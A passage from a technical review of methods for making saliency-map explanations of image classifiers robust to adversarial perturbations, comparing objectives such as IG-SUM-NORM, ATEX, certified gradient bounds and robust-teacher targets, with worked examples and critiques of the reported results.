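The intersection for the flower photograph in the first section rose from 0.1 to about 60 percent. That was an extreme case, but the average for flowers also rose a lot, mostly because of adversarial training, which needs no explanation loss. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training added only 7 points, and the 1-norm term added another 26.

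Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as very small. On Fashion-MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 85.4 percent, which is not very small, though adversarial training alone lowered it almost as much. On flowers, accuracy fell from 86.8 to 82.4 percent, a difference of only six photographs in a test set of 136.

Much of the explanation loss also remained after training. When training stopped on MNIST, the prediction loss was typically about 1 and the 1-norm term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architectures are unsuited to stable maps. They also found that training didn't converge if λ or β was too large.

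### Treating pixels differently

Sarkar and colleagues object that this method treats equal changes alike, whether the pixel was important or not. One of their two regularisers lets the clean map act as a limit. If a pixel counted in favour of the correct class, a perturbation may strengthen it at little cost but should not weaken it. Writing Aᵢ for the pixel's score on the clean image and Δᵢ for the change in that score, the loss is

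$$\sum_{i:\, A_i \Delta_i < 0} |\Delta_i| \;+\; \sum_{i:\, A_i \Delta_i \ge 0} |A_i \Delta_i|$$

If a pixel's score falls by 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 whether its clean score is 0.8 or 0.05. If the score rises by 0.1, the penalty is 0.08 for a clean score of 0.8 and 0.005 for a clean score of 0.05. Important pixels are therefore better protected than unimportant ones against increases in their scores, but not against decreases, although weakening an important pixel seems more likely to mislead a person.

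The other regulariser controls the shape of the maps at a randomly perturbed image. It rescales each map into a probability distribution over the pixels and compares it with the uniform distribution U:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{\text{runner-up}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{\text{true}})$$

Reducing this loss concentrates the map for the correct class on a few pixels and spreads the map for the second most likely class evenly. Sarkar and colleagues justify this by saying that objects are rigid and usually fill a small part of the picture. This assumption about where the evidence lies would be a poor one for a texture, or for a disease that affects a whole lung.

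*Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, a 2022 workshop paper by Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, compares the method of Sarkar and colleagues with IG-SUM-NORM. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Sarkar method, which reached a top-k intersection of 81.0 percent on MNIST and 81.5 percent on Fashion-MNIST, about nine points above IG-SUM-NORM on each. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images.

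### Constraining the outputs instead of the maps

Tang and colleagues object to clean-input targets because the second derivatives take a lot of computation and the clean map may be too noisy to be worth copying. Their alternative, ATEX (adversarial training on explanations), changes only what the network should output at certain inputs.

The method relies on the gradient pointing in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the score doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to some direction, the gradient must point along that direction. For instance, if moving along x₂ never changes the score, all the attribution belongs to x₁.

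ATEX starts with a trained network f, which it keeps frozen, and trains a new network g. It computes a SmoothGrad map of f at the image x and moves a short distance along that map to a point xⁱ. From there, it moves in a random direction at right angles to the map, which gives a point xᵖ. The new network should give the same output at xᵖ as the frozen one gives at xⁱ:

$$L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^i} \sum_{x^p} L\big(g(x^p), f(x^i)\big)$$

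The map only determines where to sample, so training doesn't have to differentiate it. Tang and colleagues say that specifying a correct explanation may be unnecessary when the goal is stability. But ATEX still has a target in effect, because it pushes the new network's gradient toward the direction of the frozen network's smoothed map. This target doesn't change during training. If the frozen network relies on a shortcut, the new network will learn to rely on it too, because it is trained on the frozen network's outputs and not on the labels.

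In an attack on Fashion-MNIST that tried to suppress the 50 most important pixels, ATEX had a top-k intersection of 0.75 for the smallest perturbations, against 0.67 for a network that used softplus but no further defence. For perturbations four times as large, the figures were 0.70 and 0.48. The comparison network did slightly better in one case, a small targeted attack on MNIST. These tests used small networks and small greyscale images. Even a 784-pixel image has 783 independent directions at right angles to its explanation map, and larger images have more, so random sampling may easily miss the worst one in larger images.

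Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the network's own map to decide which features to hide. At each training step, they:

1. compute the input gradient and rank the features by it;
2. replace the k lowest-ranked features with random values (for text, they replace a low-ranked word with the previous high-ranked one);
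3. penalise the difference between the output for the original input and the output for the masked one.

If the output must not change when these features do, their gradients should shrink towards zero. The aim is to make the map less noisy rather than to resist an attacker. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and memory use doubled.

Ismail and colleagues erased the highest-ranked pixels from MNIST test images and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell faster after saliency-guided training than after ordinary training for every saliency method they tried, which suggests that the maps had become more faithful. They restricted this test to MNIST because its black background is a natural replacement for erased pixels. In other images, accuracy might fall only because the replacement pixels are unlike the network's training data.

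This procedure resembles Sufficiency, the VisFIS objective that hides whatever people marked as irrelevant, but it instead treats the features the network currently relies on less as irrelevant. If a network already relies mainly on a hospital tag and less on the lungs, the procedure can scramble the evidence from the lungs and train the network to predict without it.

### Guaranteed limits on the change

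A search can fail to find a damaging perturbation even if one exists. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, therefore calculate a range that must contain every input gradient an attacker could produce. They call an explanation δ-input-robust if, for every feature i,

$$\Big| \max_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} - \min_{x' \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \Big| \le \delta_i$$

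where T is the set of inputs the attacker can reach, 𝓛 is the output or loss being explained, and δᵢ is the allowed range for that feature.

Wicker and colleagues use interval bounds, which the R4 method later adopted. They pass an interval of possible inputs forwards through the network to get an interval for every activation. A backward pass then combines these into intervals for the gradient. This pass multiplies one uncertain quantity by another, so they needed a rule for multiplying intervals.

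Suppose one number lies between 1 and 3 and another between 2 and 4. Their midpoints are 2 and 3, and each can vary by 1 in either direction. The rule multiplies the midpoints to get 6 and lets the product vary by 2·1 + 1·3 + 1·1 = 6 in either direction. This gives a range of 0 to 12, which is wider than the true range of 2 to 12. Calculating the bounds for a whole network takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

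The range can show that an attack is impossible. Suppose the gradients of two features must lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and between 0.2 and 0.4, and an attacker wants the map (0, 1). The closest map within these ranges is (0.5, 0.4), which has a mean squared error of 0.305 from the attacker's target. If an attack succeeds only when this error is below 0.1, no perturbation in T can succeed. When the closest map's error is below the threshold, an attack may or may not exist, because the ranges may include maps that no perturbation in T produces.

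Because the calculation is differentiable, training can also narrow the range, without a clean map or a search. The same method can bound the effect of small changes to the weights, such as those an attacker might make to hide the network's biases. Wicker and colleagues report that theirs was the only training method to produce networks with certified explanations on all six of their datasets, which ranged from financial tables to medical images.

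### Larger learning rates

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues reported that ordinary training can produce much more stable gradient maps if the developer raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Large updates overshoot wherever the loss curves sharply as the weights change, so training can settle only where the loss is fairly flat. A loss that is flat with respect to the weights also tends to be flat with respect to the input, because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights. A small change to the input therefore affects that layer's output in the same way as some small change to its weights would.

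The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that the loss is smooth. It also assumes that a certain ratio, which depends on the sizes of the layers' weights and activations, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

They tested the idea on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Their sensitivity score measures how far an attack can rotate the map, with a deduction if the log-probabilities also change. Without a deduction, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

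| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

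The larger learning rate gave about the same stability as the explicit penalty with roughly a quarter of the computation, and accuracy was only one point lower. It also raised accuracy by six points over ordinary training, so the learning rate in ordinary training was probably too low for accuracy as well as stability. A developer who has already tuned the learning rate might gain less. The comparison doesn't include Chen and colleagues' objective, and all the networks were trained from scratch on fairly small datasets.

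Maps made from attention weights behaved differently from gradient maps. Larger learning rates can make them less stable, even while the gradient maps improve, because they let the attention become more concentrated. In a standard transformer, the softmax function makes the attention weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Suppose there are two image patches and the attention is split evenly, at (0.5, 0.5). If the network can concentrate its attention only as far as (0.6, 0.4), an attack can move this map by at most 0.14. If the network can reach (1, 0), the map can move by 0.71.

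When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights don't have to sum to 1, larger learning rates stabilised the attention maps too. They present this as a test of their explanation, not as a finished remedy. The result depended heavily on the activation function, and a network with the new attention can't reuse existing pretrained weights.

### What stability costs

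The last row of the table above shows that a stability score means little by itself. Replacing the activations in the trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones gave perfectly stable maps but only 10 percent accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes.

Wicker and colleagues demonstrate a milder version of the problem on a small dataset of two interlocking half-moons. As they widened the region in which the gradient had to stay constant, the curved boundary between the classes straightened until the network was a linear classifier. Its maps were then perfectly stable, but it had to misclassify some points because no straight line separates the half-moons. A smaller region lets the gradient vary from one training point to the next, which is usually enough for good accuracy.

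Adversarial training can have drawbacks too. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 percent on Imagenette. The saliency maps were concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images. But relative output stability, for which lower scores are better, got worse on all three datasets, for example rising from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

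Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps can fluctuate even when the outputs barely change, but there is another possible explanation. The measure divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Adversarial training makes the output change less, so the ratio can rise even if the map has become steadier.

They added a block after an early layer to blur the network's feature maps. This lowered the score to 11.8 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. The block did not restore the lost accuracy, and accuracy on Imagenette fell by another four points.

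Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, argue that there is also a trade-off within the map itself. They explain a network that has already been trained, so their method doesn't change its weights. Their map m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and multiplying the image by the map should leave enough evidence for the network to recognise the object. Since

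$$m \odot (x + \delta) = m \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

lower values in the map suppress more of the perturbation δ but also remove more of the image x. A map of zeros is completely robust, and the network can recognise nothing in the resulting blank image.

Lim and colleagues derive a limit on how large a perturbation must be to change the classification of the masked image. The limit is inversely proportional to the sum of the map's values, so sparser maps can be more robust. Their evidence for the other half of the trade-off, that accuracy increases with this sum, is weaker. The formula they cite is an upper limit on the loss that rises with the sum, which doesn't show that the loss falls. The blank image is a better argument that a map can be too sparse.

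### Stable maps of the wrong feature

Chen and colleagues think it plausible that stable maps will help remove shortcuts, because a network's predictions shouldn't be reliably attributable to a shortcut. But some shortcuts are very reliable, such as a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph, which can be as easy to detect after a tiny perturbation as before it.

The previous section's example of two features that always agree shows the problem. If both features equal the label s (1 or −1), every training input is (s, s). Linear models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then all give a score of 2s. Each model's gradient is the same for every input, so the distance between its clean and perturbed maps is zero.

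The objective of Chen and colleagues can't separate them either. They proved that for one-layer models, with λ = 1, the 1-norm as the size and a separate limit of ε on the change to each feature, their objective reduces to

$$g\big(-y\langle w, x\rangle + \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big)$$

where g is a loss such as ln(1 + eᶻ). All three weight vectors have a 1-norm of 2. With ε = 0.1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−1.8)), or about 0.153, for each of them.

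Suppose the second feature becomes random after training. The model (2, 0) is still always right, and (0, 2) is right half the time. The model (1, 1) is right whenever the features agree. When they disagree, its score is zero. If it breaks these ties with a coin toss, its overall accuracy is 75 percent.

| Weights | Distance between clean and perturbed maps | 2019 objective, ε = 0.1 | Squared gradient on feature 2 | Accuracy when feature 2 is random |
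|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.153 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.153 | 1 | 75% |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.153 | 4 | 50% |

A supplied mask that marks the second feature as irrelevant would separate the models, as the fourth column shows. Other choices can break the tie without a mask, but not for a good reason. Limiting the total length of the perturbation, instead of the change to each feature, would replace the 1-norm with the length of the weight vector and favour (1, 1). Saliency-guided training would favour whichever feature already had the larger weight. Starting from (0.5, 1.5), it would scramble the first feature and push the weights towards (0, 2).

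In real networks, stable maps may also fail to line up with the object. Gali and colleagues observed that networks trained with the method of Chen and colleagues often had very sparse, dark maps. They asked ten people about examples of these maps, and all ten said the maps did not line up with the object. Chen and colleagues had reported that their maps agreed much better with human perception, but they based this on looking at examples.

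Gali and colleagues suggest that training had pushed both the gradient and its rate of change close to zero. This fits the objective, which penalises large gradients. But shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the ranking of the pixels unchanged, so that alone can't explain why the highlighted pixels missed the object.

They also proposed a score that multiplies a map's stability by its agreement with a reference map. They had no correct maps for these datasets, so they took the reference from an adversarially trained network, which agrees perfectly with the reference by definition. Even so, IG-SUM-NORM scored higher than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST with the top-k intersection (51.5 against 46.1), but lower with Kendall's correlation (0.58 against 0.63).

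## Using the saliency maps of a robust model as the target

Gali and colleagues took their reference maps from an adversarially trained network, because the input gradients of such networks tend to look like the object in the picture. Other researchers have used such maps as training targets. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student network on ordinary images with an explanation loss that makes its maps more like the teacher's.

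The aim of matching these maps is often to make a network's predictions robust. Robust networks tend to have plausible gradients, and these researchers wanted to know whether giving a network plausible gradients also makes it robust.

### Smoothed gradients from a robust teacher

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They made the targets in three steps:

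1. They gave the teacher adversarial training, with a limit on the total length of the perturbation.
2. For each training image, they computed the teacher's SmoothGrad map for the correct class, using 50 noisy copies.
3. They set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero.

For example, if the scores are 0.8, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.8, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.51, so only 0.8 and −0.8 are kept. The negative values can matter because, in the map for a handwritten 3, they mark gaps where extra ink would turn the digit into a 6 or an 8. A person's outline of the 3 would leave those gaps out.

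The student's objective for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} - \lambda_d \cos\big(J_c(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|J_c(x)\|$$

Here J_c(x) is the student's input gradient for the correct class and I(x) is the target. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so the third term keeps the gradient small.

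A small example shows how each term can make a network more robust. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, the first feature equals y, and the second equals 0.1y. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. The three linear models below all give the correct score of 1 when y is 1:

| Weights | Score after the worst attack | Cosine with the target (1, 0) | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
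| (0.5, 5) | −0.1 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| (0, 10) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Only the first model is robust to the attack, because it ignores the second feature, whose signal is smaller than the perturbation. A robust teacher would have the map (1, 0), so both terms favour the first model. If we swap the entries of the target, the cosine term favours the last model, but the size term still favours the first. A student could therefore gain some robustness even from a wrong target.

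### Scrambling the targets

Noack and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from the target's content by randomly shuffling the pixels of each target map. A shuffled map has the same values as the original but no longer shows where the evidence is.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for the group of students with about 85 percent accuracy on clean images. The attacks change each pixel by up to 4 or 8 units on a scale of 0 to 255.

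| Training | Clean images | Attack of 4 units | Attack of 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Gradient shrinking alone | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Robust SmoothGrad targets, scrambled | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Robust targets without smoothing | 85.39 | 39.93 | 8.20 |
| Robust SmoothGrad targets | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
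| The teacher | 90.34 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

Under the weaker attack, scrambled targets raised accuracy from less than 1 percent to 29 percent, so much of the protection came from shrinking the gradients. Putting the values back in their original places added another 17 points. Under the stronger attack, scrambled targets gave almost no protection, so nearly all of the 14.25 percent depended on where the values were.

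Here the content of the target changed how the network behaved, not just how its map looked, whereas in the visual question answering experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, random targets worked as well as human ones. The target also had to come from a robust teacher, since an ordinary network's maps did no better than scrambled ones, even after the same smoothing and thresholding.

A second experiment supports this. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10 and 100 percent of each target's pixels. As they scrambled more, accuracy under attack fell, even though the student's gradients became smaller. If small gradients alone explained the student's robustness, accuracy should have risen.

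The control has two weaknesses. First, scrambled targets are harder to match. On MNIST, the student's gradients agreed less with the target as the scrambling increased, so students with scrambled targets had a poorer match as well as the wrong content. The teacher's map for a different image might be a better control, because it would keep the smooth, object-like shapes. Second, Noack and colleagues chose λ_d and λ_m using the unsmoothed robust targets and reused those values for all the other targets, which may have put the ordinary and scrambled targets at a disadvantage.

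The row for gradient shrinking alone differs from the method with targets in more than the missing cosine term. It penalises the gradients of all ten class scores, whereas the method with targets penalises only the gradient of the correct class's score.

Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretability itself contributes to robustness, because the SmoothGrad targets look clearer than the unsmoothed ones and worked better. But SmoothGrad also averages the teacher's gradient over a neighbourhood of the image, so it may be a better measure of what the teacher relies on when the input changes. SmoothGrad's advantage was also smaller in a second group of students, which had about 79 percent clean accuracy. In that group, smoothing added 2.5 points under the stronger attack, but the unsmoothed targets did slightly better when the attack had a limit on its total length.

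### Reusing a teacher for other tasks

Noack and colleagues say that their method is not a practical defence, because it needs a robust network to supply the targets. In the last row of the table, the teacher was more accurate than the student both on clean images and under attack, so a developer who needed a robust CIFAR-10 classifier could just use the teacher. On MNIST, the student did beat its teacher under the strongest attack, but its accuracy was only 11.5 percent, against the teacher's 5.5 percent, which is too low to be useful as a defence.

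The method makes more sense if one teacher can serve several tasks. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) starts with a teacher adversarially trained on one dataset, replaces its final layer, trains only the new layer on a second dataset, and then freezes the whole teacher. The student can have a different architecture because it copies the teacher's gradients, not its weights.

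Two loss terms make the student's gradients resemble the teacher's. The first is the squared difference between the two gradients for the same image, which compares them pixel by pixel. The second compares their general appearance using another network, the discriminator, which takes a gradient as input and estimates the probability that it came from the teacher. The discriminator learns to tell the two sources apart while the student learns to produce gradients that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's.

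If the two datasets have images of different sizes, Chan and colleagues resize, crop or pad the student's images before giving them to the teacher. These operations are differentiable, so the teacher's gradient can still pass back to the original pixels.

Chan and colleagues report that students beat their teachers on both clean and attacked images, and that some came close to a network trained adversarially on the new dataset from the start. The method did not beat the best defences of the time. The students probably did better than their teachers because they trained all their layers on the new task, while the teachers' frozen layers had learned their features from other images.

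Matching gradients can also take less computation than adversarial training, which needs about eight forward and backward passes per update with a seven-step search. An update that matches gradients takes roughly two to two and a half times as much computation as an ordinary update, plus the computation needed to run the teacher and the discriminator.

However, the teacher's explanations are less trustworthy here. One of the pairs Chan and colleagues describe applies a teacher trained on handwritten digits to photographs of animals and vehicles, after averaging the three colour channels into one. Only this teacher's final layer was trained on photographs. Its gradients may still help the student resist small perturbations, but there is little reason to think they show the correct evidence for "horse".

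A robust teacher is easier to justify when its original task is close to the new one. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that networks built on a robust ImageNet model kept object-like gradients on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while networks built on an ordinary ImageNet model did not.

### Training a network to draw the map

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, attach a small network, the explainer, to an image classifier. The explainer takes the features from the classifier's last convolutional layer and enlarges them into a map the size of the image. Its targets are SmoothGrad maps from a robust twin, which has the same architecture as the classifier but has had adversarial training. The two parts train together on

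$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \big\|E(h) - g(f', x)\big\|^2$$

where h stands for the classifier's features, E for the explainer, and g(f′, x) for the twin's map. The map is now an output of the network and not a derivative, so training doesn't need a second differentiation. Producing a map took 9 milliseconds, compared with 972 for SmoothGrad and 1,385 for integrated gradients.

To evaluate the maps, Zeng and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every image with a constant, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the map had found pixels that carry more information about the label. With 80 percent of the pixels replaced, the accuracies in percent were:

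| Map that chose the pixels | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 82.2 | 38.3 |
| Input gradient, ordinary network | 80.0 | 36.8 |
| SmoothGrad, ordinary network | 69.9 | 32.7 |
| SmoothGrad, robust twin | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| Occlusion | 57.7 | 24.1 |
| Explainer with targets from an ordinary network | 81.5 | 37.9 |
| Explainer with targets from the robust twin | 54.9 | 19.8 |

The explainer with robust targets did best here, except that occlusion was slightly better on CIFAR-10 when only 20 percent of the pixels were replaced. With targets from an ordinary network, the explainer was hardly better than random, even though the targets themselves scored much better than random. It apparently failed to learn them, perhaps because coarse features can't predict scattered bright pixels. As with the scrambled targets, robust maps may do better partly because a network can learn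 them more easily.

Zeng and colleagues test whether the highlighted pixels are informative to a newly trained network. The original classifier may not have used those pixels, so the test doesn't establish their claim that the maps are more faithful. In their own results, the robust twin's maps, used directly as explanations of the ordinary classifier, scored better than the classifier's own gradients. Yet the twin's maps depend on the twin's weights and would stay the same if the ordinary classifier relied entirely on a patch in the corner.

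The explainer has a similar problem. The classifier's prediction doesn't pass through the explainer, so the explainer could highlight a dog while the classifier used the grass. Zeng and colleagues checked that the explainer's maps changed when they replaced the weights of the classifier's last block with random numbers. This shows that the maps depend on the classifier's features, but not that they highlight the features the classifier used to make its prediction.

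### The map depends on the adversarial training

A developer who uses a robust teacher has to decide which perturbations to train it against, and this choice affects the target. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, explain why. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by approximately δ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the largest possible rise is

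$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot g = \varepsilon \|g\|_1$$

Adversarial training with this limit on each pixel therefore works approximately like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. As with the linear models in the previous section, a limit on the total length of the perturbation penalises the length of the gradient instead. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a length of 5, but their absolute sums are 5 and 7. The limit on each pixel therefore penalises (3, 4) more, while the limit on total length penalises both equally. Gong and colleagues also derive a limit for groups of pixels that encourages maps with a few bright patches.

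Some of the clean look of a robust map thus comes from the type of attack the developer chose, not from where the evidence is. The strength of the attack matters too, as Gong and colleagues found on Imagenette with a limit on each pixel:

| Strength ε | Concentration of the map (Gini index) | Usefulness of the ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 46.5% | 1.81 | 89.0% |
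| 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95 | 90.5% |
| 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12 | 84.1% |
| 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97 | 78.9% |

The Gini index is low when a map spreads its scores evenly and high when a few pixels account for most of the total. To measure usefulness, the researchers trained new networks on images without the highest-ranked pixels and on images without the lowest-ranked ones, and took the difference in accuracy. The maps became steadily more concentrated as training got stronger, but they were most useful at the weakest setting. The differences in usefulness are only about one percentage point, so the exact best setting is uncertain.

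Some direct evidence favours robust maps. Gong and colleagues also used computer-generated images for which they knew which region distinguished the classes. With a limit on each pixel, the share of highlighted pixels that were inside this region rose from 16 to 31 percent, and the share of the region that was highlighted rose from 44 to 65 percent. When the scoring also counted the region that shows where the object is, both figures fell slightly, because the robust maps leave much of that region dark.

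*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps from skin-lesion classifiers trained on 2,400 images of melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. The robust networks' maps were generally sharper and lay mostly within the lesion, but they changed a lot with the strength of adversarial training. For one image, a network with weak adversarial training highlighted mainly the hairs on the skin, while networks with stronger training highlighted the lesion. At a strength of 4, the maps were clear for three of the four images shown and noisy for the other. At 8 and above, the maps became very noisy.

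The best strength also seemed to depend on the saliency method. Occlusion gave its clearest maps at 4.5, and Grad-CAM at 1.5. The researchers judged all of this by looking at examples, which is enough to show that the maps vary but not how often they are wrong.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best training strength, the one that gives the clearest explanation. This would be a poor way to choose a target, because someone has to decide which map is clearest. A doctor who prefers a map that highlights the lesion to one that highlights the hairs is using knowledge of where the evidence should be, and might as well outline the lesion and use the outline as a supplied target.

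The researchers also suspect that robust early layers are enough to give clear maps. When they retrained the later layers of a robust network on ordinary images, its accuracy rose by 3 points and its maps became less noisy.

The maps also depend on the random seed. Margeloiu and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in the seed, which sets the order of the training images, and got noticeably different maps for the same lesion. They do not say whether they used adversarial training. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks on Imagenette with different seeds and slightly different training images, and found that the maps within a pair were much more similar after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The seed is therefore probably a smaller problem for a robust teacher than the choice of adversarial training strength, and averaging the maps of several teachers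 could reduce the seed's effect further.

### Robust maps and human judgement

Gong and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the gaze of experts identifying 200 species of birds. The table shows the percentage overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels in each network's map and in the gaze map:

| Training strength | Adversarial training | Adversarial training weighted by gaze |
|---|---|---|
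| 0 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| 0.1 | 32.9 | 35.1 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 50.6 |

Ordinary adversarial training barely changed the overlap. The weighted version uses the gaze map as a supplied target. It perturbs pixels in the direction that raises the loss if experts ignored them, and in the opposite direction if experts looked at them most. With this version, the overlap rose by 17 points and classification accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 percent.

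In their examples, the ordinary network's maps cover most of the bird, whereas the experts look mainly at one part, such as the head. A map can therefore look like the object without highlighting what an expert would use to identify it. Gong and colleagues point out that the network may have found other useful features, so a low overlap with gaze doesn't mean that the map is wrong. Still, the low overlap shows that a robust teacher can't replace expert annotations in a task like this one.

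The March 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues, which added a smoothing block to adversarial training, also used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the input-gradient maps were. Adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. Adding the smoothing block hardly changed these figures, but it kept the maps steadier under random noise than adversarial training alone did.

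The maps stayed about as faithful to their own networks. In a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far accuracy drops, the score for input gradients on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.20 to 0.23 with adversarial training and to 0.24 with smoothing. This supports using a robust network's map to explain that network, but does not show whether the map would be faithful to a student trained to match it.

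Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
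| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Most of the improvement in trust came from adversarial training. Smoothing added only 0.06, too little to matter in practice, although it had a larger effect on how informative the maps seemed. Some participants described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharp but incomplete, with parts of the object's structure missing. Even the best maps scored only slightly above the midpoint of the trust scale.

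The participants did not know which network had produced each map. On the two datasets in the study, the adversarially trained networks misclassified about 20 percent of unperturbed test images, and the ordinary networks about 10 percent. The robust networks did far better under attack, but on normal images the participants rated them about one point higher for trust despite their higher error rate. A developer who chose a teacher by such ratings would be choosing it for how plausible its maps look.

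## Targets computed without annotators: class images, diffusion models and learned masks

In the previous section, student networks became more robust after they learned to produce gradients like a robust teacher's. The plausible look of those gradients may not be why, because the teacher had already learned to resist attacks and the students may have acquired its robustness in some other way. To test whether plausible gradients themselves help, Ganz, Kawar and Elad needed plausible targets that didn't come from a robust network (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2023). Annotators can outline a horse, but they couldn't supply these targets, which specify how each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph should change to make the horse look more like a frog.

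Ganz and colleagues needed a target g(x, c) of that kind for every training image x and every class c. Their objective for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x, c)\big)\Big]$$

where f_c is the score for class c. The network trains only on unperturbed images, and no term rewards small gradients.

### Pointing the gradient at a class

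Three of their four targets assume that the gradient for a class should point from the present image towards images of that class. Ganz and colleagues choose a representative r for the class and use r − x as the target. They tried three kinds of representative:

- one arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every x;
- the average of all training images of the class;
- the nearest neighbour, which is the image of the class (from a limited sample) whose pixel values are closest to those of x.

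For example, suppose an image has two pixels with values (0.2, 0.6), and the average frog is (0.5, 0.4). The class-mean target for "frog" is (0.3, −0.2), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second should raise the frog score.

These targets are crude. The vector r − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so a network that matched the class-mean targets everywhere, in size as well as direction, would score each class by how close the image's pixels are to the class average. With nearest-neighbour targets, it would score each class by how close they are to the nearest sample image from that class. Both are old classification methods that do badly on photographs, so a developer doesn't want the network to match these targets too closely. This may be why the best λ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.2 for these three targets but 1.5 for the fourth.

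### A target from a diffusion model

The fourth target comes from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which the noisy picture xₜ would become more probable. This direction is the gradient of log p(xₜ), called the score function, which is unrelated to class scores. If the network also receives a class label c, it estimates the gradient of log p(xₜ | c), the direction that would make the picture more probable for that class.

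A classifier estimates p(c | xₜ), the probability of the class given the picture. Bayes' rule connects the three quantities:

$$\log p(c \mid x_t) = \log p(x_t \mid c) + \log p(c) - \log p(x_t)$$

The overall frequency of the class, p(c), doesn't depend on the picture, so it disappears when we differentiate:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

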